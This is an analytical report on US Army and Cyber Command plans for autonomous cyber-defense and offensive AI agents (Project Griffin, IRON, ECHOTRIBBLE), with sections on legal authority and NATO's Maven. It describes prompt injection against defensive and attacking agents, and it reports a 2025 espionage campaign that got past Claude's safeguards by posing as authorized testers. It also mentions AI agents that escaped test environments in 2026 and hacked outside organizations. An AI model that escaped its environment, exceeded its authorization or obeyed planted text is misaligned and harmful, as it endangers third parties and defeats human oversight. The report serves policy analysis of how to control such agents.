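Project Griffin is an Army pilot for agents that would routinely alter live systems. It is separate from Army Cyber Command's own agents, and the command has not described a case in which one of those altered a live system. In August 2026 the Army asked companies for a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON), which would block traffic and disconnect computers on the Army's network when it found signs of an attack.

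### The April exercise

Project Griffin grew out of an Army exercise with 14 technology companies on April 27, 2026, the second such event. In September 2025, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll had met about 15 chief executives to discuss AI for field units, budgeting and supply, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The April exercise dealt only with cyber defense. Participants had to propose agents that could defend the Army's networks, as well as ways to work around the weaknesses of running old and new systems together.

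The event lasted half a day, and nobody simulated the attacks in detail. Each executive suggested how to handle the crisis, then took questions from officers and officials, Breaking Defense reported. The scenario assumed that the enemy's AI would adapt faster than people could respond, so the exercise could not test whether it would. Several participants, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell cyber defenses. Still, the assumption was plausible. Much of the discussion was about how newer AI models speed up the search for software flaws, according to Axios, and Anthropic and OpenAI had released models with strong cyber skills that month.

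Eubank concluded that telling people to "patch faster" was unrealistic. He distinguished human speed and machine speed from "organizational speed," which presumably includes the time needed to get permission. Suppose an intruder's program doubles the number of infected computers every five minutes. If a team needs half an hour to investigate the first one and get approval to disconnect it, 64 computers will be infected by then. A better detector would shorten only the time spent finding the problem.

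Eubank therefore wanted AI to do more than assist people. If it only assisted them, he said, "we're going to be more behind than we believe." The group also discussed which processes the Army could eventually automate completely.

Officials had 17 to 20 ideas and chose three to pursue first, according to Breaking Defense's *Army cyber defenses need ‘dedicated funding’ for AI, top official says*. One of them, Project Griffin, covers automated responses to attacks. The other two involve agents that deceive intruders and agents that audit the security of the Army's networks and vendors.

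### Panoptic Junction

The Army already had an AI tool for detecting attacks, called Panoptic Junction. It began with guidance from Eubank's predecessor, Barrett, who asked in early 2023 for ways to automate tasks that people find hard to get right. Booz Allen Hamilton built the prototype, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD using Army tool to fulfill directive under AI executive order*.

The tool looks especially for intruders who "live off the land," meaning they use legitimate programs already on a system. An intruder who signs in with a stolen password and uses the administrator's own remote-control software leaves no malicious file to find. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that broke into US critical infrastructure, works this way. The Army based one of its two main test scenarios on similar behavior.

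Panoptic Junction works in two stages. One set of AI functions reads threat intelligence and the records that officials use to authorize a system, and identifies the most important risks for that system's design. A second set searches the event logs for signs of those risks. This should focus the search, but it depends on accurate records. If somebody has connected a server without documenting it, the first stage may overlook the risks the server creates.

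Barrett said in DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot* that the prototype's misses were either failed attacks or "behaviors that could be categorized as benign." This is only partly reassuring, because someone whose attack failed may try again, and an intruder who uses the network's own legitimate tools is trying to look benign. Reducing false alarms was one of the pilot's goals, but the Army did not publish their rate.

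In August 2026, more than three years after Barrett's guidance, the tool still mainly detected threats. Pugh, the Army's cyber adviser, praised it for identifying them and asked how the Army could let it "take action and actually do something," according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*.

### From an alert to a blocked connection

The Army's solicitation for IRON describes the missing response. Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* reproduces the solicitation's main requirements, and DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* adds details about the controls. Together they make the intended response fairly clear, though the Army has left much of the design to the companies. A hypothetical example shows the sequence.

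IRON must take in security alerts from many sources in nearly real time. For example, a laptop in a supply office might contact an unfamiliar internet address at two in the morning and then try to sign in to 40 other computers. Sensors on the network would record both events, and security products would turn them into alerts.

**Assessment.** IRON, which the Army calls a "context filter," then has to judge whether the alerts indicate a real threat. It might look up the address in threat reports, check whether the laptop's user is on duty, and search for a scheduled security scan that would explain the sign-in attempts. A language model seems most useful at this step because the relevant information may be in written reports as well as structured logs.

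The system outputs a confidence level, for example 92 percent that an intruder controls the laptop. The Army has not published how IRON should calculate this level.

Administrators set **response tiers**, which specify in advance what each level of confidence permits. In this example, 92 percent confidence might be enough to block the internet address for an hour but not to disconnect the laptop.

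IRON sends its command to a *policy enforcement point*, a security product that carries it out. The solicitation gives Tychon, which manages computers on a network, and Microsoft's Defender antivirus as examples. Firewalls can also be enforcement points. In the "zero trust" approach, which assumes that an intruder may already be inside the network, one component decides what to allow and enforcement points apply the decision, as NSA's *Automation and Orchestration Pillar* explains. IRON would initially issue seven types of command, ranging from temporary firewall blocks to patches for software flaws.

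IRON opens or updates a service ticket for every action, so a reviewer could see what it did to the laptop and, if the ticket includes the evidence, why. These tickets would not show attacks that IRON dismissed as false alarms. To find those, the Army would also need a record of each decision not to act.

This design gives IRON operational access by any definition, but through products the Army already uses. That makes the access easier to limit, because an administrator can let IRON's Defender account isolate a computer but not delete files. However, one wrong command from IRON can affect every computer a product manages, which may be thousands.

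### Thresholds, the kill switch and undo

Pentagon and Army administrators must be able to set, adjust and audit the confidence thresholds by hand. These thresholds largely determine how autonomous IRON is. If they are so high that no alert qualifies, IRON can only recommend actions, but if administrators lower one, the same software starts to act. Pugh said that agents would respond "in conjunction with a human operator," or perhaps autonomously in the future, but the solicitation already asks for automatic action. The Army can buy the ability now and leave it switched off. Administrators could then turn it on by changing the settings, without a new contract or new software, so who may change them and who is told matter as much as what the software can do.

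A threshold also works as intended only if the scores are accurate. Of the alerts that IRON scores at about 90 percent, nine in ten should be real. If only six in ten are, a threshold of 90 percent will permit far more mistakes than the administrators intended. The Army can check this by having analysts investigate a sample of alerts at each score level, and it would have to repeat the check whenever it changed the model.

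The decision to disconnect a machine should depend on the harm that disconnection could do as well as on IRON's confidence. Disconnecting a spare laptop on weak evidence does little damage, but cutting off the server that carries a brigade's fuel orders could be seriously harmful even if IRON's confidence is 95 percent.

To handle mistakes, the solicitation requires a "master kill switch" that stops pending autonomous actions at the higher tiers within seconds and an "undo" function that reverses the commands agents have sent to enforcement points.

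The kill switch works only on actions that are still pending. If IRON blocks an address in half a second, nobody can stop it in time. The switch is more useful against a long run of mistakes, for example if IRON has queued 500 computers for disconnection and someone notices after the first 20. Designers could add a 30-second delay before the most disruptive actions, but this would also give an intruder 30 more seconds to act. An intruder who gained control of the switch could also turn off the automated defense.

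Undo can reverse a command more easily than its effects:

| Command | What undo can restore | What it may not restore |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary firewall block | The connection; most delayed email will arrive later | Time lost on an urgent message, such as a request for medical evacuation |
| Isolating a computer | Its network access, if the management software can still reach it | Work that depended on the computer; a technician may have to visit it |
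| Patching a flaw | The old version of the software, in many cases | Evidence in memory that a restart erased; removing the patch also brings back the flaw |

Even a correct block has an effect that undo cannot reverse, because an intruder who loses a connection may realize that somebody has noticed.

Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads both the Defense Information Systems Agency and the Defense Cyber Defense Command, raised a broader problem in November. He said that the department must defend its networks "agentically" to keep pace with its adversaries. But *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026) reports that he also asked his audience to imagine automating a configuration change on their current networks, and warned of second- and third-order effects. Blocking one server might stop a second from updating its records, and a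 third might then release supplies based on old figures. Reconnecting the first server would not correct those shipments.

Stanton's remedy is to simplify and standardize the networks so that people can see what a change will affect. That is a much bigger job than buying agents. The April exercise had already shown that the Army's mix of old and new systems was a weakness, which suggests some parts of the network will be ready for automatic responses long before others.

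### What false alarms mean for automatic blocking

The invented network from the earlier Panoptic Junction example has 1,000,000 events a day, 100 of them hostile. One hypothetical detector catches 95 percent of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. A stricter one catches 80 percent and wrongly flags 0.001 percent.

| Result per day (invented numbers) | Looser detector | Stricter detector |
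|---|---|---|
| Hostile events flagged | 95 | 80 |
| Hostile events missed | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless events flagged | About 1,000 | About 10 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 9 percent | 89 percent |

If the looser detector could block automatically, more than nine in ten of its blocks would hit legitimate activity, compared with about one in nine for the stricter detector. The looser detector catches 15 more hostile events but raises about 990 more false alarms, or 66 for each extra event caught. Using it for automatic blocking therefore makes sense only if a missed hostile event does, on average, at least 66 times as much harm as a wrong block.

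That could easily be true for a one-hour block on an obscure website, but it probably isn't for disconnecting a server. This is a good reason to have several thresholds. IRON could automatically block what the stricter detector flags and pass the rest of the looser detector's alerts to analysts. If the looser detector flags everything the stricter one does, the analysts would get about 1,005 alerts a day, 15 of them real, which is a lot for a small team to review.

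A detector that misses 20 hostile events may miss fewer than 20 intrusions, because an intruder usually has to take several steps and each gives the detector another chance. If an intrusion produces three events, and the stricter detector has an independent 80 percent chance of catching each, it will miss all three less than 1 percent of the time. But the chances are often not independent, because an intruder who has found a technique the detector does not recognize can use it at every step.

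Microsoft's Project Ire shows how much the proportion of hostile events matters. The AI system takes apart suspicious files to decide whether they are malicious. Microsoft reported that in early tests on Windows drivers, 98 percent of the files it called malicious were malicious (a precision of 0.98), and it found 83 percent of the malicious files (a recall of 0.83). For some files from advanced attackers, its evidence was strong enough to justify having Defender block them automatically.

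But if half of the test files were malicious (an assumption for this example), those figures imply that Ire wrongly flagged about 1.7 percent of the harmless ones. At that rate, the invented network would have about 17,000 false alarms a day and 83 real ones. Ire judges files rather than network events, so the actual numbers could differ. Still, a company bidding for a project like Griffin could truthfully advertise 98 percent precision for a product whose alarms would be mostly false on the Army's network. The Army therefore needs to know the product's false-alarm rate on Army traffic.

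### The October awards

The Army issued the solicitation on August 20 and gave companies a week to respond, and more than 100 did. On October 12, Pugh said the Army had cut the list to ten and then to two, according to DefenseScoop. Later that month, the Army named the winners as Amazon Web Services, which had taken part in the April exercise, and World Wide Technology, a technology contractor.

Harper reported that the two awards total $2.6 million. The ceiling on the existing Maven contract is about 500 times as high. The Army describes Griffin as a pilot, and the awards pay for prototypes, so IRON was still in development rather than defending the network.

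World Wide Technology is working with Crogl to connect agents to the tools and data that cyber teams already use. Keith Linenberger, a vice president at World Wide Technology, wrote that they would do this partly through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking language models to other software. He said his company was doing similar work for the Air Force. Amazon's part is not public. Army Cyber Command's Task Force Secure will run the system, while its Task Force Lexington continues to build agents for cyber work roles.

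Cost could limit how much the Army uses IRON. Wayne Sok, the product manager for defensive cyber warfare, warned companies against offering a cheap pilot that became expensive later, and asked for help keeping token costs down. If a language model read all 1,000,000 events in the invented example at 500 tokens each, it would process 500 million tokens a day. If ordinary software filtered the events first and the model spent 20,000 tokens on each of the looser detector's 1,095 alerts, it would process about 22 million tokens a day. The cheaper design relies on the filter to pass on the right events. An attacker could try to run up the bill, or use up the available computing power, by setting off thousands of alerts.

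Pugh wants a dedicated budget for AI in cyber defense because Army Cyber Command cannot pay for it from its operating funds alone. Without that budget, even a successful pilot might not lead to a system in regular use.

### More autonomy in wartime

Pugh and Eubank have raised the idea of giving agents more freedom in war than in peacetime, and the false-alarm example is a good argument for it. Suppose a war begins and 10,000 of the day's 1,000,000 events are hostile instead of 100. The looser detector now flags 9,500 hostile events and about 990 harmless ones, so roughly 91 percent of its alerts are real. Its accuracy has not changed, and it makes about as many wrong blocks each day as before. But it now catches 1,500 more hostile events than the stricter detector, with about 980 more false alarms. Automatic blocking with a looser threshold could therefore be worthwhile even if a wrong block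 did somewhat more harm than a missed event.

This assumes that the detector works as well in war as in peace. A capable enemy would probably save its best techniques for a war, so the detector might catch less than 95 percent. The enemy could also make harmless activity look hostile so that the Army disconnects its own computers. A wrong block may also do more harm in war, since a unit that loses its network for ten minutes during a battle may have no other way to send a warning.

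The department could add such rules to Cyber Command's Cyber Protection Conditions, which require stricter security on military networks as the threat rises. *Towards Centralized Orchestration of Cyber Protection Condition (CPCON)* (2025), a paper with an author at the Naval Postgraduate School, calls the way organizations now apply these conditions "largely manual, inconsistent, and error-prone." It presents a prototype that sends out the required security measures from one place, isolates compromised parts of a network and verifies that the measures took effect. The Army could attach a set of IRON thresholds to each condition. When a commander declared a higher condition, IRON would automatically have more freedom to act until that condition ended.

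An enemy might then try to raise the condition with a noisy but harmless attack. If this persuaded a commander to loosen the thresholds, the agents' own response to a second attack could do the damage. Some commands, such as isolating a headquarters' main servers, might therefore need a person's approval in every condition.

Stanton's plans for SIPRNet, the Secret network, suggest another way to limit the risk. He would let a corps commander take risks with data inside the corps' own part of the network, with security controls at the boundary to protect everyone else. His plans concern data sharing, but the same boundary could apply to agents. A commander under attack could give agents more freedom locally without exposing other units to their mistakes, as long as the agents' accounts had no access beyond the boundary.

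### Legal questions and new weaknesses

Pugh acknowledged "different levels of policy and legal questions" about autonomous responses but did not list them. Blocking traffic on the Army's own network is probably the easiest case, because administrators and antivirus software already do it, and the solicitation limits IRON to the Army's part of the department's network. The law may be less clear if a block interrupts a contractor's or an ally's service, or if nobody can say which official authorized the setting that allowed the block.

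Deception and "disruption" could raise harder questions. The April exercise covered ways to lure and manipulate an enemy's AI agents, and Pugh said in October that the Army would use agentic AI for "network defense and disruption." Disruption could mean cutting off an intruder inside the Army's network, which is ordinary defense. It could also mean interfering with the computer the attack came from. That computer may belong to an innocent company or be in a neutral country, and the operation would need a different kind of authority.

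Sok's main security concern was that the agents would increase the Army's *attack surface*, the set of places where an attacker can try to get in. DefenseScoop reported him saying that adversaries could attack the agents themselves, so vulnerable agents would leave the network more exposed than before. An agent like IRON is open to prompt injection, and it has accounts on the products that control the Army's computers. An intruder might get it to treat an attack as a scheduled scan, or to isolate the computers of the team investigating the attack. The service tickets could also be useful to a spy, because they would describe weaknesses the Army had found and how it responded.

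Ordinary software can reduce these dangers by checking each command before it reaches an enforcement point. For example, it could block the isolation of more than ten computers in an hour, or of any computer on a protected list, regardless of IRON's confidence score. These limits would hold even if an intruder had taken over the agent, as long as the agent's account could not change them. But a limit of ten an hour would slow the response to a real attack that had infected 64 computers.

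## Agents for offensive cyber operations

Project Griffin's agents would act on the Army's own network, where a mistake would mostly harm the Army. An offensive agent would act on other people's computers, often in another country, while the owners tried to stop it. US Cyber Command wants far more money for AI in both kinds of work, and Army Cyber Command has begun a project called ECHOTRIBBLE for agents meant mainly for attack.

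### Cyber Command's budget request

Cyber Command asked for $5 million for "AI for Cyber Operations," its first separate budget for AI, in fiscal 2026. It asked for $138 million for fiscal 2027, which began in October. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) reported that the command expects to spend less after that: $124 million in 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030. The program is in the research and development budget, so the command may expect to pay for finished tools from other accounts. The $138 million is about 3.5 percent of the nearly $4 billion that Rudd told senators the command controls.

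The offensive part of the request would pay for AI that develops targets, plans operations automatically and analyzes what a mission depends on. Cyber Command hopes to choose targets faster and offer commanders more options. For defense, it wants quicker analysis of malware from "hunt forward" missions, in which its teams search partner countries' networks for intruders. Another part covers shared needs, including language models at several classification levels, staff training and "agentic AI frameworks."

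Most of the offensive work described there is planning, and an agent that only plans an attack is advisory, like one that drafts a situation report. But Rudd also said that the command was using AI to improve "exploitation" and "maneuver," which in cyber operations mean getting information out of foreign systems and moving between them. He did not say whether the AI runs commands on those systems itself or helps a person decide which to run.

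Congress has not granted the money. *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* (Hadley, 2026) reports that a stopgap law froze Pentagon spending levels through December 11. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for the department, but this is not law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a proposal dated December 8, would extend the stopgap to March 19, 2027. If the AI program continued until then at $5 million a year, it would receive about $2.3 million, compared with $64 million at the rate the command requested. The $2.3 million estimate assumes that Congress funded the 2026 request in full and makes no exception for the program.

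### Many pilots and interchangeable models

Cyber Command's plan to switch freely between AI models extends to Chinese ones. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, then its chief AI officer, told Axios that operators might want "an open-source made-in-China model" and that the command had to be able to run it, with "no politics." The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed the danger of depending on one supplier, but where a model was made can also create risks. In *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton Assistant Secretary of War for Cyber Policy* (Sutton, 2026), the Pentagon's cyber policy chief warned a House committee that attackers can compromise models at every point in the supply chain, from the training data to the deployed system. This risk is a particular concern if the command uses a Chinese model in an operation against China.

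Novotny said the command would prove that a model did what it was told before using it. The command would therefore need new tests each time it switched models, and it is unclear who would keep track of the tests. Ronzelle Green, a former head of research at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, replaced Novotny in September 2026. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) describes pilot projects scattered throughout the command and quotes one official as saying that everyone was "doing their own 'home brew' thing." The Cyber National Mission Force, the part of the command that defends the country against foreign hackers, has had an AI task force since 2024. The command's budget request would spread the work further by creating similar task forces across the organization.

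### The March 2026 cyber strategy

The White House published *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* on March 6, 2026. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* quotes the strategy's commitment to adopt agentic AI rapidly "in ways that securely scale network defense and disruption." Pugh used the phrase "network defense and disruption" in October about the Army's plans. In both cases, "disruption" could include action outside US networks.

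Rudd told senators that the strategy gave cyber forces "additional operational latitude," but did not say which operations had become easier to approve. A promise to adopt agents does not itself authorize their use in attacks. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, found that executive orders from the current and previous administrations had encouraged AI in cybersecurity but had not produced new policies, laws or authorities for its use in cyber operations.

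### ECHOTRIBBLE

Army Cyber Command wants ECHOTRIBBLE to move through computer networks by itself, find targets and "neutralize" them. Some of the project's documents are public, and The Intercept obtained others, which Biddle described on October 19, 2026. The command told contractors in a question-and-answer document that the project was "primarily focused" on offensive missions.

*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a public event page specifying that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight," including on systems with no outside connection. The Army could set "predefined triggers" that determine what the agents attack and where, but it also wants them capable of "Self-Directed Behavior." These requirements are compatible if the Army chooses the target and the agents choose how to reach it. The agents would have much more autonomy if a trigger could cover,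 for example, any enemy air-defense computer.

The question-and-answer document gives examples of neutralizing: "disabling the threat completely or temporarily, deleting the threat from the target." In the second example, the threat seems to be something on a computer, such as a malicious program. Elsewhere the command writes of "threats/targets," as if the computer itself could be the threat. The difference matters to whoever approves an operation, because removing a program from a server may not affect the owner's other work, while disabling the server could stop everything that depends on it. "Neutralize" also covers both temporary and permanent shutdowns, though a temporary one does less harm. The examples may not be a complete list.

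The project is at an early stage. Army Cyber Command's technology center and its partner, the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, held an event for possible contractors in Augusta, Georgia, on June 24. It drew 43 people from 29 organizations, including Amazon Web Services and an Air Force cyber squadron. Companies then submitted 65 papers, and five companies presented their ideas in October. The organizers picked one of the five on October 8 but did not name it publicly. There was no contract yet.

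The June slides give a prototype delivery date of around November 23, about six months after the start of work. That date looks unrealistic because the organizers did not choose a company until October. If the work still takes six months, a prototype could arrive in April 2027 at the earliest. ECHOTRIBBLE is therefore a plan, and there is no public evidence that the Army has tested or used it.

Army Cyber Command did not respond to The Intercept's questions, including one about how it would prevent accidental damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), which summarizes the outlet's article. A week earlier, according to Ceder, Eubank had said that all work was "human-in-the-loop." That assurance covered agents already at work, such as those from Task Force Lexington, but not ECHOTRIBBLE. Still, a requirement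 for minimal oversight would be hard to reconcile with it once ECHOTRIBBLE was in use.

### Who must approve an attack

Army Cyber Command's power to buy an offensive agent does not include authority to release it. Rudd described the Army's cyber headquarters as one of four that carry out operations in support of combatant commands. Authority to conduct those operations runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the combatant commander. Sutton supervises cyber policy and the readiness of cyber forces, but her office has no operational authority in that chain.

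Under US law, the secretary of defense may conduct military cyber operations "when appropriately authorized." The law also classifies clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activities, so they do not need the written presidential finding required for covert action.

Presidential policy determines how often the White House has to approve an operation. President Obama's 2012 directive required the president's approval for operations with significant consequences. In 2018, President Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, under which the president can delegate to the secretary of defense the authority to approve operations within defined limits. The memorandum is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how far the current delegation extends or whether it treats agents differently from other tools.

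| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves unclear for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Title 10, section 394 | The secretary needs proper authorization to conduct cyber operations | Whether an authorization can leave the route to software |
| 2018 presidential memorandum | Operations stay within the authority that the president delegates | Whether agents need narrower limits; the text is secret |
| Title 10, section 395 | The secretary notifies Congress within 48 hours of a sensitive operation | Whether the clock starts when people release an agent or when it acts |
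| Title 10, section 396 | The department reports to Congress on legal reviews of cyber weapons and on their use | Whether a new model in an old weapon needs a new review |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding | The 2023 edition does not cover cyber capabilities |

The last row is the most surprising because the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. The exclusion dates from the original 2012 directive and remains in the January 2023 edition. For the weapons it covers, the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Unless the department has changed the exclusion since, a drone that selects and attacks targets by itself may need approval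 from several of the Pentagon's most senior officials before its development begins, while ECHOTRIBBLE does not need that review.

Excluding cyber tools from the directive made more sense when they were programs that followed fixed instructions. Other rules still apply, including the law of armed conflict and the reviews of cyber weapons. When Axios asked about the danger to civilian infrastructure, Novotny pointed to existing military rules and said the command would never release a "human-out-of-the-loop tool." That assurance is useful, but Novotny has since left the post. The department could make it binding by extending the directive to cyber agents.

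Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, writing in Just Security, propose a different remedy. They want high-risk offensive operations that use the most capable agents to require executive-level authorization and a documented risk assessment, modeled on the process for covert action. This would partly reverse the move toward delegation and slow some operations, though the delay would matter little for those that take months to prepare.

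### Approving a route that does not exist yet

When a human team attacks a network, the people who approve the plan can examine the target, the intended effect and the expected route. If the operators find an unexpected computer, they can stop and ask. An agent that chooses its own route decides some of these details after the plan is approved.

Suppose a commander approves a six-hour shutdown of a server that schedules an enemy's fuel trains. If the agent has to choose among four systems at each of five points on the way to the server, it could take 1,024 different routes. Nobody can review them all, so the commander can only approve limits, such as which networks the agent may enter, what it may do there and when it must stop.

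Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company and used to work on cybersecurity for the government, told The Intercept that an agent might go through a US water utility because the enemy had taken over a computer there, and shut down the utility as well. The example is plausible because, as Rudd told senators, foreign adversaries frequently work through American-owned networks without the owners' knowledge. Approval to attack a foreign military server would not ordinarily cover a US utility.

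Novotny said that if the command trained a model to hack an entire country, "we know going in about hospitals, schools and so on." A list of protected sites helps if the agent can recognize them, but a clinic may share a commercial server with a military supplier, and there may be nothing on the server that identifies the clinic. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation told The Intercept that current public AI lacks the deep knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognize a bad idea. A soldier might wonder why a supposed military server holds appointment records, and an agent might also notice this discrepancy, but its operators would need evidence that it does so reliably.

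ECHOTRIBBLE's requirements make it difficult for an agent to ask permission whenever it reaches something outside its limits. The Army wants the agents to report back as little as possible so that they aren't discovered, and to work on systems with no outside connection. An agent in such a system can't ask permission, and nobody can send it an order to stop. Its designers must therefore decide in advance whether it gives up when it is unsure or uses its own judgment. Some missions will fail if it gives up, but letting it use its own judgment means the commander approves decisions without knowing what they will be.

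Software could spread without supervision before language models existed. Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010 and widely attribute to the United States and Israel, reached computers in many countries but was built to damage only particular equipment in Iran's nuclear program. Its developers wrote the conditions for causing damage into the code, where a lawyer or engineer could check them before release. A language model's choices, however, depend partly on the text it finds, which the enemy controls on an enemy network.

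Prompt injection is therefore a greater problem for an attacking agent than for one that works on its own side's networks. Dotterrer and colleagues call it the foremost unsolved security problem in frontier models. They cite a 2025 study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind defeated 12 recently published defenses, with success rates above 90 percent. A defender who suspected an agent was on the network could plant text designed to send it to a hospital's network, then publish the evidence.

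One compromise is to let the model choose the route but have ordinary code check the final target against fixed conditions before causing any effect. ECHOTRIBBLE's "predefined triggers" may be meant to work this way. The check would reduce the risk of attacking the wrong target but would not protect the computers the agent passes through.

Such decisions also raise questions under the law of armed conflict, which requires forces to distinguish military from civilian targets and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Dotterrer and colleagues note that these principles rely on human reasoning. They also cite research suggesting that an AI system can sometimes act in the spirit of the law without a human in the loop, and might avoid mistakes that people make under stress. This argument is reasonable for decisions that take seconds, but weaker for choosing a target in a planned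 operation, when people usually have time to think.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Agents have already done most of the work in at least one reported hacking campaign. In November 2025, Anthropic published a report on an espionage operation it had detected in September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's Claude against about 30 organizations worldwide and automated 80 to 90 percent of the campaign, according to the Congressional Research Service. It got past Claude's safeguards largely by pretending to be a security company doing authorized tests.

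People still chose the targets and approved the removal of data. Dotterrer and colleagues call the case the first autonomous cyber attack, but it is better evidence that an agent can carry out most of an operation between human decisions. The percentage of the work done by an agent is also a poor measure of who was in control. If people perform only 100 of a campaign's 1,000 steps, the agent has done 90 percent of the work, even if people made every important choice.

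Some researchers doubt that the campaign was as autonomous or as successful as Anthropic reported. The company had records of Claude's actions that outsiders lacked, but it also had an interest in showing that its models were powerful and that it could catch people who misused them. Dotterrer and colleagues accept that the agent broke into several networks despite errors in its reasoning. The campaign involved spying rather than damage, so it does not show that an agent can limit damage to the right computer.

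Later evidence suggests that the technical obstacles are shrinking. Just Security reported that leading models scored near zero on a set of expert-level offensive security challenges until mid-2025, then reached 60 percent by late fall. The AI agents that broke out of test environments in 2026 hacked outside organizations that nobody had told them to attack. Dotterrer and colleagues are more cautious, writing that agents often stop after one objective or get distracted from serious flaws by minor ones. But one of their main examples is GPT-5.2 Codex's score of zero on a test of long operations, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

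Dotterrer and colleagues' point about consistency has held up better. An agent that succeeds half the time has about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent test attempts. In a real operation, the first failure may alert the defenders, so the relevant figure is the agent's 50 percent chance of succeeding on the first attempt. The missions also require judgments such as whether an action is worth the risk that the enemy will identify the attacker. Dotterrer and colleagues say no current benchmark measures these judgments.

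### The control deficit and the adversaries

Dotterrer and colleagues use the term *control deficit* for the growing gap between what cyber agents can do and people's ability to use them responsibly. They argue that its causes reinforce one another. Unreliable and opaque agents give operators good reason not to trust them, so organizations delay using them. Officials then lack experience of real use and struggle to write good rules. Meanwhile, adversaries adopt the same technology, which leaves less time to fix the original problems.

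This view is the informed judgment of four researchers, not a measurement. They reached it through three months of weekly meetings, a literature review and advice from anonymous experts. They don't oppose offensive agents, which they assume will become part of daily operations, but they want research on controlling them to keep up.

Sutton argued before the House committee for adopting AI quickly, saying that countries that adopt it first will gain advantages over "fast followers" and that hackers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are already using it. Google had reported in February that attackers were using its Gemini model at every stage of their operations. Another argument for agents is the limited size of cyber forces. Rudd said his forces were ready but "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment," and skilled operators take a long time to train. Just Security's article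 cites research showing that Russia's cyber operations in Ukraine became cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion as Russia used up its initial technical resources. Agents might have let Russia keep up the pace.

These are good reasons to expect offensive agents to spread, and to doubt that the United States would give them up while others used them, but they are weaker reasons to release agents with little oversight. An American agent reduces the danger from an enemy's agent only if it can disrupt the attack or deter the enemy from launching it. In the best-known example of an adversary using an agent, people kept the decisions about targets and stolen data. Sutton herself proposed automating work "in lower risk areas" so that people could concentrate on specialized skills, and an unsupervised attack on a foreign network does not fit that description.

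The Army can also get some of the experience that Dotterrer and colleagues consider missing by testing agents on training ranges, without attacking anyone. It could build imitation hospitals and utilities on the ranges, plant misleading text, and count how often the agents enter systems they should have avoided. Bad results would be a strong reason to delay deployment, but good results would not settle whether to deploy the agents, because a range is simpler than a real network.

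Just Security's article also proposes that states promise never to use such agents against the systems that control nuclear weapons. A government could make that promise sincerely and still break it if an agent entered one of those systems without recognizing what it was. The other country might have only minutes to decide whether the intrusion was a mistake.

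## Allied armed forces and NATO

US allies have published much less about agents than the US has, and most of it concerns exercises. The best-documented case is NATO, whose main AI system is a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System. NATO's Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and runs the alliance's technology, completed the purchase on March 25, 2025. The system went to Allied Command Operations, which plans and conducts NATO operations from its headquarters in Belgium, SHAPE.

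### NATO's Maven

NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists the system's intended uses as combining intelligence, targeting, planning and speeding up decisions, with language models among the tools. The purchase took six months and was one of the fastest in NATO's history. In mid-April 2025 NCIA expected the command to start using the system within 30 days, but staff did not begin training until August, according to Ruitenberg's *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (2026).

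By March 2026 the Maven system had reached the joint command at Brunssum in the Netherlands, and an admiral told Janes (2026) that the command at Norfolk, Virginia, would get it in April or May. NRDC-ITA (2026) reported that the Italy-based staff who lead NATO's rapid reaction force finished a Maven course in January.

NATO's Maven Smart System reached "full technical operational capability" on June 22, 2026, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NATO's security board also cleared it for the alliance's classified network. Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs NATO's Task Force Maven, said the clearance covered "everything, including exercises, missions and activities." But in late November, Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reported that the system had achieved only initial operating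 capability that year. The outlet may be wrong, or the software may be complete while some headquarters are still learning to use it. David told Forces News that generals and admirals supported the system but that his own peers, the "frozen middle," preferred to stick with PowerPoint.

More than 10,000 people have accounts on NATO's version of Maven, about a tenth of the number on the US version, according to AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. By June, a task force of eight people had connected 15 other systems to it, David said in AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). Users had also built about 50 applications of their own.

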